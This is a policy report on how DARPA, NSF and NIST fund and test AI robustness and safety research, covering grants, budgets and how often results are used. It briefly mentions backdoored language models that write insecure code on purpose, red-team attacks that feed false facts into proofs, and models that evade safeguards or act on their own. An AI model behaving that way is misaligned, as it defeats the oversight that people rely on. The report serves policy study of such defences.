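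An exercise like SABER's would show what happens when somebody does. It would also pick up details that are easy to leave out of a theory, such as glare on the camera or an officer who ignores a strange report. The army would know it had a problem if the attackers succeeded, but a failure would show only that this team had not managed it in the time available, and a software update might change the result.

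With a system like CLARA's, the officer could see why the drone had reported a particular vehicle and reject the report if a rule was wrong. This would be useful on every flight, not only in tests, but it would not help much if the camera had misread the scene.

A CLARA system would therefore be a good subject for a SABER exercise, in which attackers could try to feed false facts into valid proofs. The current schedules make this unlikely, because SABER's last exercise should end around November 2027 and CLARA's teams won't finish until the middle of 2028.

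## How do science agencies fund the same problem?

NSF mostly lets researchers choose how to tackle a problem, then asks other researchers to judge their proposals. This is very different from GARD or TrojAI, where several teams worked on one task and an independent group scored their work. NIST mainly contributes tests and guidance.

NSF's closest counterpart to those programmes was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which took proposals in 2023 and 2024. A "learning-enabled system" is any system that includes machine learning, such as a self-driving car or a chatbot.

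### A public programme with private donors

NSF planned to spend $20 million on the programme, half in each of two fiscal years. Its partners were Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money. As part of its work on risks from advanced AI, Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, a quarter of the planned total.

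The donors could observe the review and read the reviewers' comments with names removed, but NSF ran the process and chose the winners. The donors' employees could not take part in a proposal, even unpaid.

The donors may still have influenced the subject. NSF wrote that the programme built on the partners' "joint goals". Its list of dangerous behaviour included systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", a common worry among people who study the long-term risks of AI.

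NSF offered two sizes of grant:

| Class | Total budget | Maximum length | Awards planned at each deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Up to $800,000 | Three years | Up to 5 |
| Synergy | $800,001 to $1,500,000 | Four years | Up to 4 |

Five Foundation and four Synergy grants of the maximum size would total exactly $10 million, the budget for one year, so NSF seems to have assumed that every applicant would request the maximum. In the first round, it funded 11 projects for $10.9 million, an average of just under $1 million each.

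These are small awards by DARPA's standards. At the university rates in the earlier example, $800,000 pays for five researcher-years, or fewer than two people for three years, with nothing left for travel or computing. But a three-year grant suits a doctoral student much better than a DARPA contract with a 12-month base period. Only American universities and non-profit research organisations could apply, so a company like Intel could not have led a project.

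### What applicants had to show about safety

The project description could run to 15 pages and had to include four sections with set headings. NSF returned a proposal without review if any of the four was missing.

- **Components.** Which parts of the system learn, and why do they suit the job?
- **Rationale.** What does "safe" mean for the whole system, in plain language, and why does it matter?
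- **Safety plan.** Under what conditions should the system be safe, and what tools will measure how safe it is?
- **Validation.** How will the team test those tools? Synergy projects had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system.

A team could define safety mathematically or through experiments, but a mathematical definition had to account for error. Suppose a home robot completes 1,000 independent trials without an accident. If the trials resemble real use, its makers can be 95% confident that the true accident rate is below about 0.3% per trial. A robot used once a day could still have an accident about once a year.

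The safety plan is useful because it makes a team's claim checkable. If a team promises safety only on dry floors, a buyer can see that the promise doesn't cover wet ones. But a team can make its guarantee easier to prove by narrowing the conditions, so reviewers had to judge whether the conditions were realistic.

NSF excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by making a model more accurate in general. Without that rule, almost any machine learning project could have qualified.

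NSF said it would count the programme as a success if developers could explain informally why their systems were safe to deploy in unpredictable environments, and back this up with rigorous evidence. The goal has no numerical target or deadline. This avoids impossible targets like some of GARD's, but makes it hard to say whether the programme worked.

### The projects and their tests

One of the first Synergy grants went to four computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania. According to the university's *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, they are teaching a robot to do kitchen tasks such as cooking pasta. The researchers write down in formal logic what the robot must do and avoid, then use pictures to show it what terms like "boil water" mean. The robot checks its own work as it goes. The team also sets up situations in which the robot is likely to fail,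 so that they can find failures in the laboratory rather than in somebody's home.

Researchers at the University of Illinois and the University of South Carolina accept that the learned part of a system will sometimes be unreliable. Tucker, writing for Illinois, describes their design, which switches control between a high-performing learned component and a more dependable one. The team hoped to test it on electric cars and small four-rotor drones by the project's third year.

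Two other Illinois researchers received $800,000, the Foundation maximum, for work on language models. Adams (2024) explains in *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* that existing safety measures often depend on people labelling a model's answers, which is slow and varies from person to person. The researchers want measures that a computer can calculate from the answers using optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another.

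For example, a model might answer "yes" to a medical question 80% of the time, but only 50% of the time after someone rewords it. Turning the first set of answers into the second means changing 30% of them from "yes" to "no", so the distance between the two is 0.3. A consistent model would have a distance near zero. For longer answers, the distance can weight each change by how much the meaning changes.

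| Project | Universities | Where the team planned to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe robot learning from logical rules | Pennsylvania | Simulation and a mock kitchen |
| Switching between learned and dependable control | Illinois, South Carolina | Electric cars and drones |
| Safety measures for language models | Illinois | LMFlow, an open-source framework for language models |
| Safety assessment of autonomous systems | Nebraska–Lincoln, Augusta | Small self-driving cars and their simulator |

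These projects cannot sensibly be ranked against one another because each team chose and ran its own test, without the independent check that even CLARA's teams face. Reviewers could reject a weak test plan at the start, but the call did not provide for outside testers afterwards.

NSF does fund some shared tests elsewhere. One award funds a public collection of data, models, attacks and defences for evaluating the safety of language models, and a challenge open to other researchers.

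NSF has archived Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and no longer accepts proposals for it. The programme's earliest projects are now finishing. *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, NSF's record of Augusta's share of the fourth project in the table, lists a $270,913 grant that ran from December 2023 to 30 November 2026. Researchers have 120 days after a grant ends to write a public summary, so Augusta's is due by the end of March 2027 unless NSF extends the grant.

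NSF's general programmes still fund similar work. NSF awarded $594,753 to *Controlling Generative Models*, a project to make the output of text and image generators more predictable. It also awarded the University of Notre Dame $594,777 for *Security Foundations of Safe Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, which studies security in machines that learn, a subject the archived programme excluded.

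### Peer review

The 2023 call sets out how NSF chooses projects:

1. A programme officer, who is a scientist, engineer or educator, selects reviewers. There are usually three to ten from outside NSF, who may write individual reviews, meet as a panel or do both.
2. The reviewers assess each proposal on two criteria. **Intellectual merit** is its potential to advance knowledge, and **broader impacts** are its potential benefits to society.
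3. The programme officer considers their advice and recommends that NSF fund or decline the proposal. A division director makes the decision, ideally within six months of the deadline.
4. A grants officer checks the business side and makes the award.

A proposal has to satisfy both criteria. Broader impacts can include national security, a stronger economy or teaching. The Illinois language model team, for example, planned to use its results in two existing courses and start a new one for graduate students.

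Under both criteria, NSF asks reviewers five things about a project: its goal, the reason for pursuing it, the method, the way the team will measure success, and the likely benefits. These are very close to Heilmeier's questions, except that NSF applicants answer them for their own idea instead of a manager answering them for a whole programme.

This makes NSF less dependent on one person's judgement. If the hypothesis behind DARPA's AIQ programme is wrong, the whole programme is in trouble, whereas NSF's 11 projects don't all depend on one theory. The disadvantage is that researchers with an idea that most experts consider mistaken have to convince several of those experts. The NSF programme officer can overrule them, but has much less freedom to do so than a DARPA manager. NSF's staff also decide what goes into a call, so researchers choose their projects only within those limits.

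NSF also has less control over a project once it starts. The 2023 call offered standard grants, in which NSF agrees to a set amount for the whole period. Researchers must report every year, and NSF can delay their other funding if they don't, but the call sets no score they must reach to keep the grant. DARPA, by contrast, can stop funding a project by declining the next contract option. An NSF team whose first idea fails can try another, which is valuable in basic research, but NSF may keep paying for a project that is making no progress.

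NSF has since loosened its review rules. According to a policy text reproduced by the University of Utah, proposals now need at least two reviews instead of three, and one may come from inside NSF. The stated reasons are to reduce the workload and avoid delays in finding three outside reviewers. McKenzie (2026), in *FYI science policy briefs*, dates the staff memo to 1 December 2025. NSF could now decide on a proposal after only one outside expert has read it, which is closer to DARPA's practice, where outside reviewers are optional.

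### Larger awards

NSF also makes awards that are too large for a single research group. In 2023, NSF and NIST set up the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society with about $20 million. The University of Maryland led the winning team, which included George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell University. The institute received as much as NSF planned to spend on all of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Its subject is also broader and includes how people affected by AI can have a say in its design.

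NSF also gave Northeastern University $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared platform that lets American researchers see the internal computations of large language models. NSF said universities had no such capability at the time. An $800,000 project can't build anything comparable, so a shared platform probably does more for small groups than slightly larger grants would.

### NIST's tests

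NIST's AI work is split between its Information Technology Laboratory and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Trump administration created in June 2025 out of the former AI Safety Institute. NIST (2026) lists five focus areas for the centre:

- helping AI spread through the US economy
- encouraging other countries to adopt American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
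- protecting American AI from adversaries

The first three items on the list are about trade and competition, and the last two overlap with the subject of GARD and TrojAI. Neither the list nor the centre's new name includes the word "safety".

In July 2026, NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on unreleased data. Developers train models on huge amounts of text and images from the internet, which may include the answers to published tests. If so, a model's score on those tests partly measures memory. NIST had kept test models secret in TrojAI for a similar reason.

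AITE relies on two groups of volunteers. Data providers supply an unreleased data set and a useful task, and learn how leading models perform on it. Model providers submit a model and see how it compares with others on the same data. NIST (2026) plans to publish the results on a leaderboard, with the uncertainty in each score. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, the agency promises to protect submissions as controlled unclassified information, which is material that isn't secret but that the government must still safeguard.

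The first three tasks in NIST's testbed programme involve quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in video. Bennet (2026) reports in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* that all three test how well models that handle both pictures and text can analyse images. NIST chose quantum science, genomics and public safety as the first subject areas, and eventually wants hundreds of tasks, data sets and subject areas.

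AITE is at an early stage, having launched with three tests and results from one model. NIST warns that a model's results may not carry over to new data and tasks, which is the problem DARPA is trying to solve with AIQ. According to NIST's plans, AITE measures ordinary performance on unfamiliar data rather than resistance to attack, so a model could top the leaderboard and still be easy to fool deliberately.

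In July 2024, NIST released Dioptra, free software for measuring how much certain attacks degrade an AI system. It has also drafted a method, the "TEVV-Athlon", for organisations that need their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a set of events, as in an athletics competition, that an organisation selects to suit its purpose. Tailored tests should be more relevant to each user, but they will make it harder to compare results between organisations.

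### Cuts and new priorities

NSF has awarded far fewer grants since 2025, although Congress has mostly protected its budget. For fiscal year 2026, the White House asked for $3.9 billion, according to Brass (2026), a former NSF programme director. Congress provided $8.75 billion, about 3% less than in 2024.

The number of new grants fell much further. NSF made an average of about 11,380 a year from 2021 to 2024 and about 8,650 in 2025, according to figures cited by AAU (2026), an association of research universities. *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reports that NSF had made only 6,200 by mid-September 2026, two weeks before the fiscal year ended. It had committed $6.3 billion, compared with $8.1 billion a year earlier. NSF can keep money it doesn't spend in the year, so some of the shortfall may be a delay rather than a loss.

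One reason is that the White House was withholding $1 billion for a project called Grand Research Challenges, according to *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (Zhang, 2026). Republicans on the House Science Committee disputed the shortfall, saying in June that total funding was "very commensurate" with earlier years. Quinn's September figures make that claim hard to accept for the year as a whole.

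NSF also has fewer people to process proposals. Cobb (2026), in *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review*, reports that by February 2026 the agency had 65% of the staff it had a year earlier, mostly because of voluntary resignations. NSF has also abolished its 37 divisions, whose directors approved awards under the 2023 rules.

Computing is especially exposed to NSF cuts. The Computing Research Association's *NSF Budget Cuts Would Put the Future of U.S. Innovation and Security* estimates that NSF funds nearly 80% of fundamental computing research at American institutions. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, a critical account of the changes, calculates that NSF's six traditional research directorates, including computing, lost 16% of their combined funding between 2024 and 2026. Each of the six lost more than 5%, although Congress had said none should.

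It is much less clear how trustworthy AI has fared within computing. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) names AI as one of two "frontier initiatives", so the subject may be safer from cuts than most. But the request would cut NSF's total budget by 54.7%, to $3.96 billion, according to Political Science Now's *A Review and Analysis of the FY2027 President’s Budget Request*. Congress rejected a similar cut for 2026 and may well do so again.

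Even grants already under way have become less secure. The Daily Climate's *NSF grant funding falls by half as Trump administration slashes science budgets* reports that the administration cancelled more than 1,600 active grants worth about $1.5 billion, mainly in science education and diversity. AI safety was probably not a major target. But NSF's 2023 call had listed wider participation by under-represented groups as an example of a broader impact, so a researcher who followed the criteria could later have found that part of the project put the grant at risk.

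The remaining money is also moving towards a different kind of award. NSF's newest directorate, for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships, grew by 46% between 2024 and 2026, according to Widder. Its $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative uses Other Transactions with payments tied to milestones, as CLARA does, and offers each team $10 million to $50 million a year. Even at $10 million, one team would receive as much in a year as NSF planned to award in all its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants at each deadline. Eos reports that unnamed sources suspect NSF cut its core programmes to pay for X-Labs. NSF has not explained the cuts. If the sources are right, NSF is becoming more like DARPA at the expense of the small grants that let a professor and one or two students test their own idea.

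## Does this way of funding produce results that last?

Before NSF borrowed from DARPA, the government had already set up several agencies along the same lines, including IARPA and ARPA-E, which funds energy research. Studies of ARPA-E suggest that managers with a lot of freedom can back unusual ideas without getting worse results, at least in the short term. It is much harder to show that the results last. Government auditors could not work out how often anyone uses what DARPA pays for, and there is little public evidence that people still use GARD's and TrojAI's work.

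### The case for powerful managers

DARPA's defenders think most research funders are too cautious. They believe that whoever designs the research should also control the money, as the think tank IFP argues in *Fund Organizations Not Projects* (2022). IFP cites former DARPA director Arati Prabhakar, who considers empowered programme managers a big part of why the model works. Short terms for managers may also help. Goldstein and Kearney point out in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (2024) that ARPA-E's managers serve about three years and can't make a career there, so they gain little from a record of safe choices.

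Bruce Draper, GARD's second manager, suggested in his Open Source Initiative interview that Silicon Valley had done less work on defences partly because most of its AI was not yet safety-critical. An attack on the AI in a car or train could injure people, while an attack on a film recommender would not. This is a good reason for the government to fund robustness research in particular, though not necessarily to fund it in DARPA's way.

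The best description of what the managers do comes from *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*, Fuchs's study of four chip technologies that DARPA supported between 1992 and 2008. The study draws mainly on about fifty interviews with DARPA staff, academics and people in industry. In her account, managers are most useful as go-betweens who know what several rival groups are doing when the groups don't know about each other's work.

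One DARPA manager described how he came to fund work on mixing germanium into silicon. A professor in Los Angeles showed him a chart of how the mixture changed a basic electrical property, with only two data points. The manager replied that "two dots don't make a program", and the professor faxed him a third data point the next day. The manager gave the professor a small amount of money, then called an IBM scientist who was already working on the same thing and gave him about $2 million. DARPA required the researchers it funded to present their work to one another at workshops. IBM also took DARPA's interest as a sign to invest its own money, and chipmakers later put the material into production.

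Fuchs chose technologies that had succeeded or that the industry already considered important, so her study can show how managers help but not how often they fail. It also had no comparison group of similar technologies that DARPA ignored.

GARD had some of the same features. Draper counted about 15 partners, with universities developing most of the algorithms and companies doing most of the testing. The big difference is that IBM could sell a faster chip afterwards, whereas a company that adds a defence to its model may pay for extra computing and lose some accuracy to stop an attack its customers have never seen.

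### What happened when managers overruled reviewers

DARPA doesn't have to consult outside reviewers, so it is hard to tell whether its managers choose better projects than a panel would. ARPA-E collects outside reviews of every full proposal but lets its managers ignore them, so the managers' choices can be compared with the reviews.

Goldstein and Kearney used ARPA-E's internal records on proposals from 2009 to 2015. Reviewers had scored most proposals from 1 to 5 on likely impact, technical merit, team and management plan. About half of the projects ARPA-E funded had low scores. Managers were more likely to choose a proposal if the reviewers disagreed about it, especially if at least one of them rated it highly.

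Suppose two reviewers give a proposal 5 and two give it 1, while all four give a rival 3.5. The first proposal averages 3 and would lose in a ranking by average score. A manager might still prefer it, because a proposal that divides experts may be more original than one they all find acceptable.

On average, the low-scoring projects did as well as the others on short-term measures. This suggests that the managers' freedom did little harm, but it doesn't show that they chose better than the reviewers would have, because the researchers could follow only the projects that ARPA-E funded. The high-scoring proposals that managers turned down might have done better. The paper discloses that Kearney works with an investment firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.

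The evidence on longer-term success is less favourable. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* (2020) reports a study in which Goldstein and other colleagues compared 25 start-ups from ARPA-E's first group of awards with 1,262 other clean-energy start-ups of the same age. The ARPA-E companies patented at twice the rate after their awards, but they were no more likely to survive, attract investors, find a buyer or go public than companies that had never applied. They did better than the companies ARPA-E had rejected, but this may only be because the agency could recognise weak applicants.

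With only 25 companies, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. If a fifth of such start-ups succeed, the success rate in a random group of 25 would usually fall between about 4% and 36%. ARPA-E could have raised the true rate from 20% to 30% without anyone being able to tell.

ARPA-E also objected that the study left out companies that grew from university projects, such as the battery maker QuantumScape, which was about to go public at a value of $3.3 billion. David Danielson, a former ARPA-E manager, added that QuantumScape and two other companies were together worth $8.5 billion, about two and a half times everything the agency had spent. That comparison is rather generous, because private investors also put money into those companies, and some of the companies might have succeeded without ARPA-E. Arun Majumdar, the agency's first director, said its job was research on breakthrough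 technologies and not creating businesses.

According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), empowered managers and active management help create the right conditions, but "their presence does not ensure success".

These findings apply only partly to AI robustness. The ones about choosing projects probably do, since DARPA's managers have at least as much freedom. The measures of success are less useful, because a new defence can produce papers and patents for a year or two before somebody breaks it. Batteries are easier to judge because their energy storage can be measured directly and nobody is trying to make them fail.

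In a 2019 paper, *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Fuchs, Goldstein, Kearney and the economist Pierre Azoulay concluded that the model works best for research with a definite mission, on a technology at an early stage, in a field where existing funders and companies are failing to develop good ideas. Defending AI fitted this description quite well in 2019. It is less clear that it does now, at least for language models, since the companies that sell them have the money and some incentive to fix their faults. They have less incentive to pay for a general theory of robustness, or for tests that their own products might fail.

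### How often the military uses the results

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 150 programmes that DARPA completed between fiscal years 2010 and 2014 in *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015). GAO found that some had transitioned to users, but DARPA had defined and recorded outcomes too inconsistently for GAO to give a reliable transition rate.

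Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) describes a programme whose outcome had apparently been recorded as "follow-on development". GAO counted the same programme as a failure to transition because its funding had ended.

Figures from other defence programmes have similar problems. In 2013, GAO reviewed programmes dedicated to getting technology into military use. The programmes reported that more than 70% of their projects had transitioned, but about a quarter of those had gone to places like test centres for further development. That would leave only a little over half of all the projects with a military user or a programme that buys equipment. Most of the programmes then stopped tracking the technology, so they could not tell whether it had been worth having. GAO also found that half of 44 completed projects in the Pentagon's Rapid Innovation Program had transitioned. DARPA's research is at an earlier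 stage, so a lower transition rate would not necessarily be a bad sign.

GAO looked closely at ten randomly chosen DARPA programmes to find out what helped programmes succeed. The two most important factors were demand from the military or industry and a link to a subject in which DARPA had a lasting interest. Both were usually apparent when a programme began. A third factor, according to Executive Gov, was working closely with likely users.

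GARD did well on lasting interest, since DARPA later launched AIQ, SABER and CLARA. Demand for its results was weaker because DARPA had ruled out military systems and data, so no particular military office was waiting for them. TrojAI had obvious potential users in the intelligence agencies, but they may not have felt much urgency about an attack that nobody had yet seen in the wild. SABER has the best prospects for demand because the military projects that supply its vehicles and drones are involved from the start.

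GAO also found that DARPA treated transition as a secondary priority and left it largely to managers with little training in it. It recommended that DARPA review each programme's transition plans at its milestones, train managers better and publish more technical data from finished programmes. The Defense Department declined to do any of the three as proposed, arguing that the director already discussed transition throughout a programme and that training tailored to each programme worked better. DARPA later moved its transition staff into the director's office, so its handling of transition may have improved since the audit.

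### What is left of GARD and TrojAI

The public evidence of continued use is patchy:

| Result | Sign that it lasted | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Armory, GARD's testbed | A newer version, developed with Army support, has replaced the one archived in 2024 | Who uses it, and how actively its developers maintain it |
| GARD's other tools | DARPA gave some of them to the Pentagon's AI office | Whether the office still uses them |
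| TrojAI's data sets | Researchers around the world have developed methods with them | How many researchers, and whether the methods work on newer models |
| TrojAI's detectors | No publicly named military or intelligence user | Whether intelligence agencies use them in secret |

In the "Commercial and Governmental Impact" section of TrojAI's final report, Reese and colleagues explain how much damage trojans could do and why organisations need defences, but they don't name an office that has adopted one of the programme's detectors. Intelligence agencies rarely say which tools they use, so this is only weak evidence that no agency has adopted one.

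A Pentagon office received GARD's tools, which counts as transition under a loose definition. A stricter definition would require somebody to rely on the tools to protect a working system, and we don't know whether anybody does.

Robustness tools also need constant upkeep. Draper hoped that developers everywhere would use ART, GARD's toolkit for them, so that when a new attack appeared, somebody could write a defence and everyone could download it. This only works if people keep adding attacks and defences after the programme ends, and DARPA doesn't normally pay for that. In Fuchs's account of the 1990s, the last of the five steps in a manager's work was "not sustaining the technology", because industry or another agency was supposed to take over. IBM took over germanium chips, and the Army's support for Armory is a smaller example. A test library that nobody updates becomes misleading fairly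 quickly, since a model can withstand every attack in it and still fail against newer ones.

IARPA is now trying to make it easier for agencies to buy technology from companies. *How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition* (Host, 2026) describes a scheme with a special focus on cyber and AI security. A company makes one submission, IARPA vets it, and government customers can browse the approved offers and move towards a contract without starting a new competition. Several agencies can buy from the same submission. IARPA collects submissions monthly until 31 July 2027.

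The marketplace could help with the problem GAO identified, because it starts with agencies that want to buy something. It will do less for a university group with a good detector but no company to sell and maintain it. TrojAI's detectors often did badly on models unlike the ones they were built for, so an agency buying one should want it tested on secret models, the way NIST tested them. If the marketplace's vetting covers only the company and its description of the product, "ready to award" won't mean that the detector works.

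### Four years is a long time in AI

TrojAI's researchers had hardly started when OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, followed by ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. TrojAI held its first round on large language models in April 2024, 17 months after ChatGPT's release. By the end of the programme, Reese and colleagues faced threats that they "did not originally imagine", such as models that write insecure code on purpose. They concluded that models were growing faster than defences were improving, and felt the programme was ending too soon.

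DARPA could reply that the problems change much more slowly than the models. The GARD call's criticism of defences that stop only known attacks is still accurate seven years later, and a proof remains valid after a company releases a new chatbot. Programmes can also change course, as TrojAI did when it added language models.

This answer is fair for theory and testing methods, but less convincing for software like TrojAI's detectors, which teams had to adapt to each new kind of model.

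Shorter programmes help only a little in keeping research up to date. GARD's research was due to finish almost five years after its call for proposals. CLARA's should finish about 28 months after its call, but that is nearly as long as the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Getting started is often the slow part. The manager in Fuchs's story seems to have needed little more than a fax and a phone call before he sent money, whereas SABER's applicants waited almost nine months after their proposals were due. Small, quick grants of the older kind would probably help more than cutting a four-year programme to two.

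### What military money does to research

Researchers have worried about DARPA's influence on universities since at least the Vietnam War. In 1969, Congress barred the military from funding research without a "direct or apparent relationship to a specific military function". The rule, known as the Mansfield Amendment, was short-lived, but Fuchs writes that it caused a much longer-lasting shift in government research funding towards the short term.

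The complaints returned after 2001 under a new director, Tony Tether. DARPA's overall funding stayed about the same, but the share going to university researchers fell by nearly half. The agency classified more of its research, placed more limits on non-US citizens, and often required universities and start-ups to join a team led by an established company. Funding depended on teams reaching set goals, typically within six to nine months, which didn't fit well with the longer schedule of a doctoral thesis.

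SABER has most of these features. GARD had few of them, since it accepted foreign teams and released its tools to everyone. Draper argued that the United States had to defend civilian systems as well as military ones, because an enemy could paralyse a city by attacking its self-driving cars.

GARD therefore shows that defence money doesn't have to mean secrecy. The other half of the objection, that the money steers what academics study, is harder to answer. Fuchs admires DARPA's managers because they can move a research community in a new direction. If they can do that for chips, they can presumably draw computer scientists towards the problems that most concern the military and away from others, such as privacy, which GARD left out.

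Restrictions on a project matter less when researchers can get funding elsewhere. A professor who can choose between DARPA and NSF can turn down a project with restrictions, but NSF is making far fewer grants than it did two years ago. Secrecy also makes results less likely to last, because outside researchers can't build on an attack or a defence they aren't allowed to read about.

Fuchs is less worried than DARPA's critics were at the time. She found that the agency had changed its priorities roughly every decade, and that under Tether its managers were still connecting people, though mostly to coordinate companies rather than to start new fields. If she's right, a secretive programme like SABER doesn't mean that DARPA has given up on open research. But a ten-year change of direction could still affect most of a young researcher's career.

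### The models that matter most belong to companies

DARPA helped to create computer networking partly because it funded so much of the early research, but it has no such position in AI. Another IFP essay argues that government bodies have less power to shape technologies that are cheap to copy and spread, and gives large language models as an example. Copying does help researchers, since TrojAI could study language models only because Meta had let people download one. But a company that keeps its weights private can decide who inspects them.

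The military is buying these models faster than it is studying them. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies in 2025. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. Anthropic was not among the eight, after a dispute over how the military could use its models.

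The bill, which Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in October 2026, would make the largest of these suppliers tell the Pentagon much more. They would have to describe their security measures, list who has access to their models' weights, and disclose past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted on its own. They would have 72 hours to report an incident such as the theft of a model's weights, and seven days to report a serious flaw or worrying behaviour. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that the information they had provided was still accurate.

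It would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, among other conditions. Which companies that covers depends heavily on how a deal's worth is defined. The Pentagon initially committed only about 1% of one $200 million agreement, so a threshold based on commitments could leave out the companies the senators have in mind.

Even if the bill passes, it would mainly require companies to report what they know. The Pentagon would learn about faults that a company had found, which is useful, but an independent team looking for a trojan or a new attack needs to be able to test the model.

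The White House has also been working on testing, mostly in private. In early August 2026 it asked AI companies to review its new safety framework (SiliconANGLE, *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework*, 2026). Two days later, Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) described the safety measures under discussion as secret and reported that lawmakers had criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing leading models that month. It still had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

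There may be good reasons to keep some of this private, since a detailed description of a test could help a company train its model to pass, and a list of weaknesses could help an attacker. But TrojAI kept its test models secret and still published its methods and scores. Without similar information, university researchers can't tell whether the government's tests cover the attacks they study, or whether their defences would improve a model's result.

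The government's main civilian testers may also be losing some of their independence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, apparently the former CAISI under a new name, to report informally to one of its offices. Closer ties to the White House could give the testers more influence over the companies, but could also make it harder to publish a bad result for a model that the administration wants the military to use.

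DARPA's planned AI Forge is the most direct attempt to give university researchers access to companies' AI models, though the companies would presumably still decide how much of those models to show.
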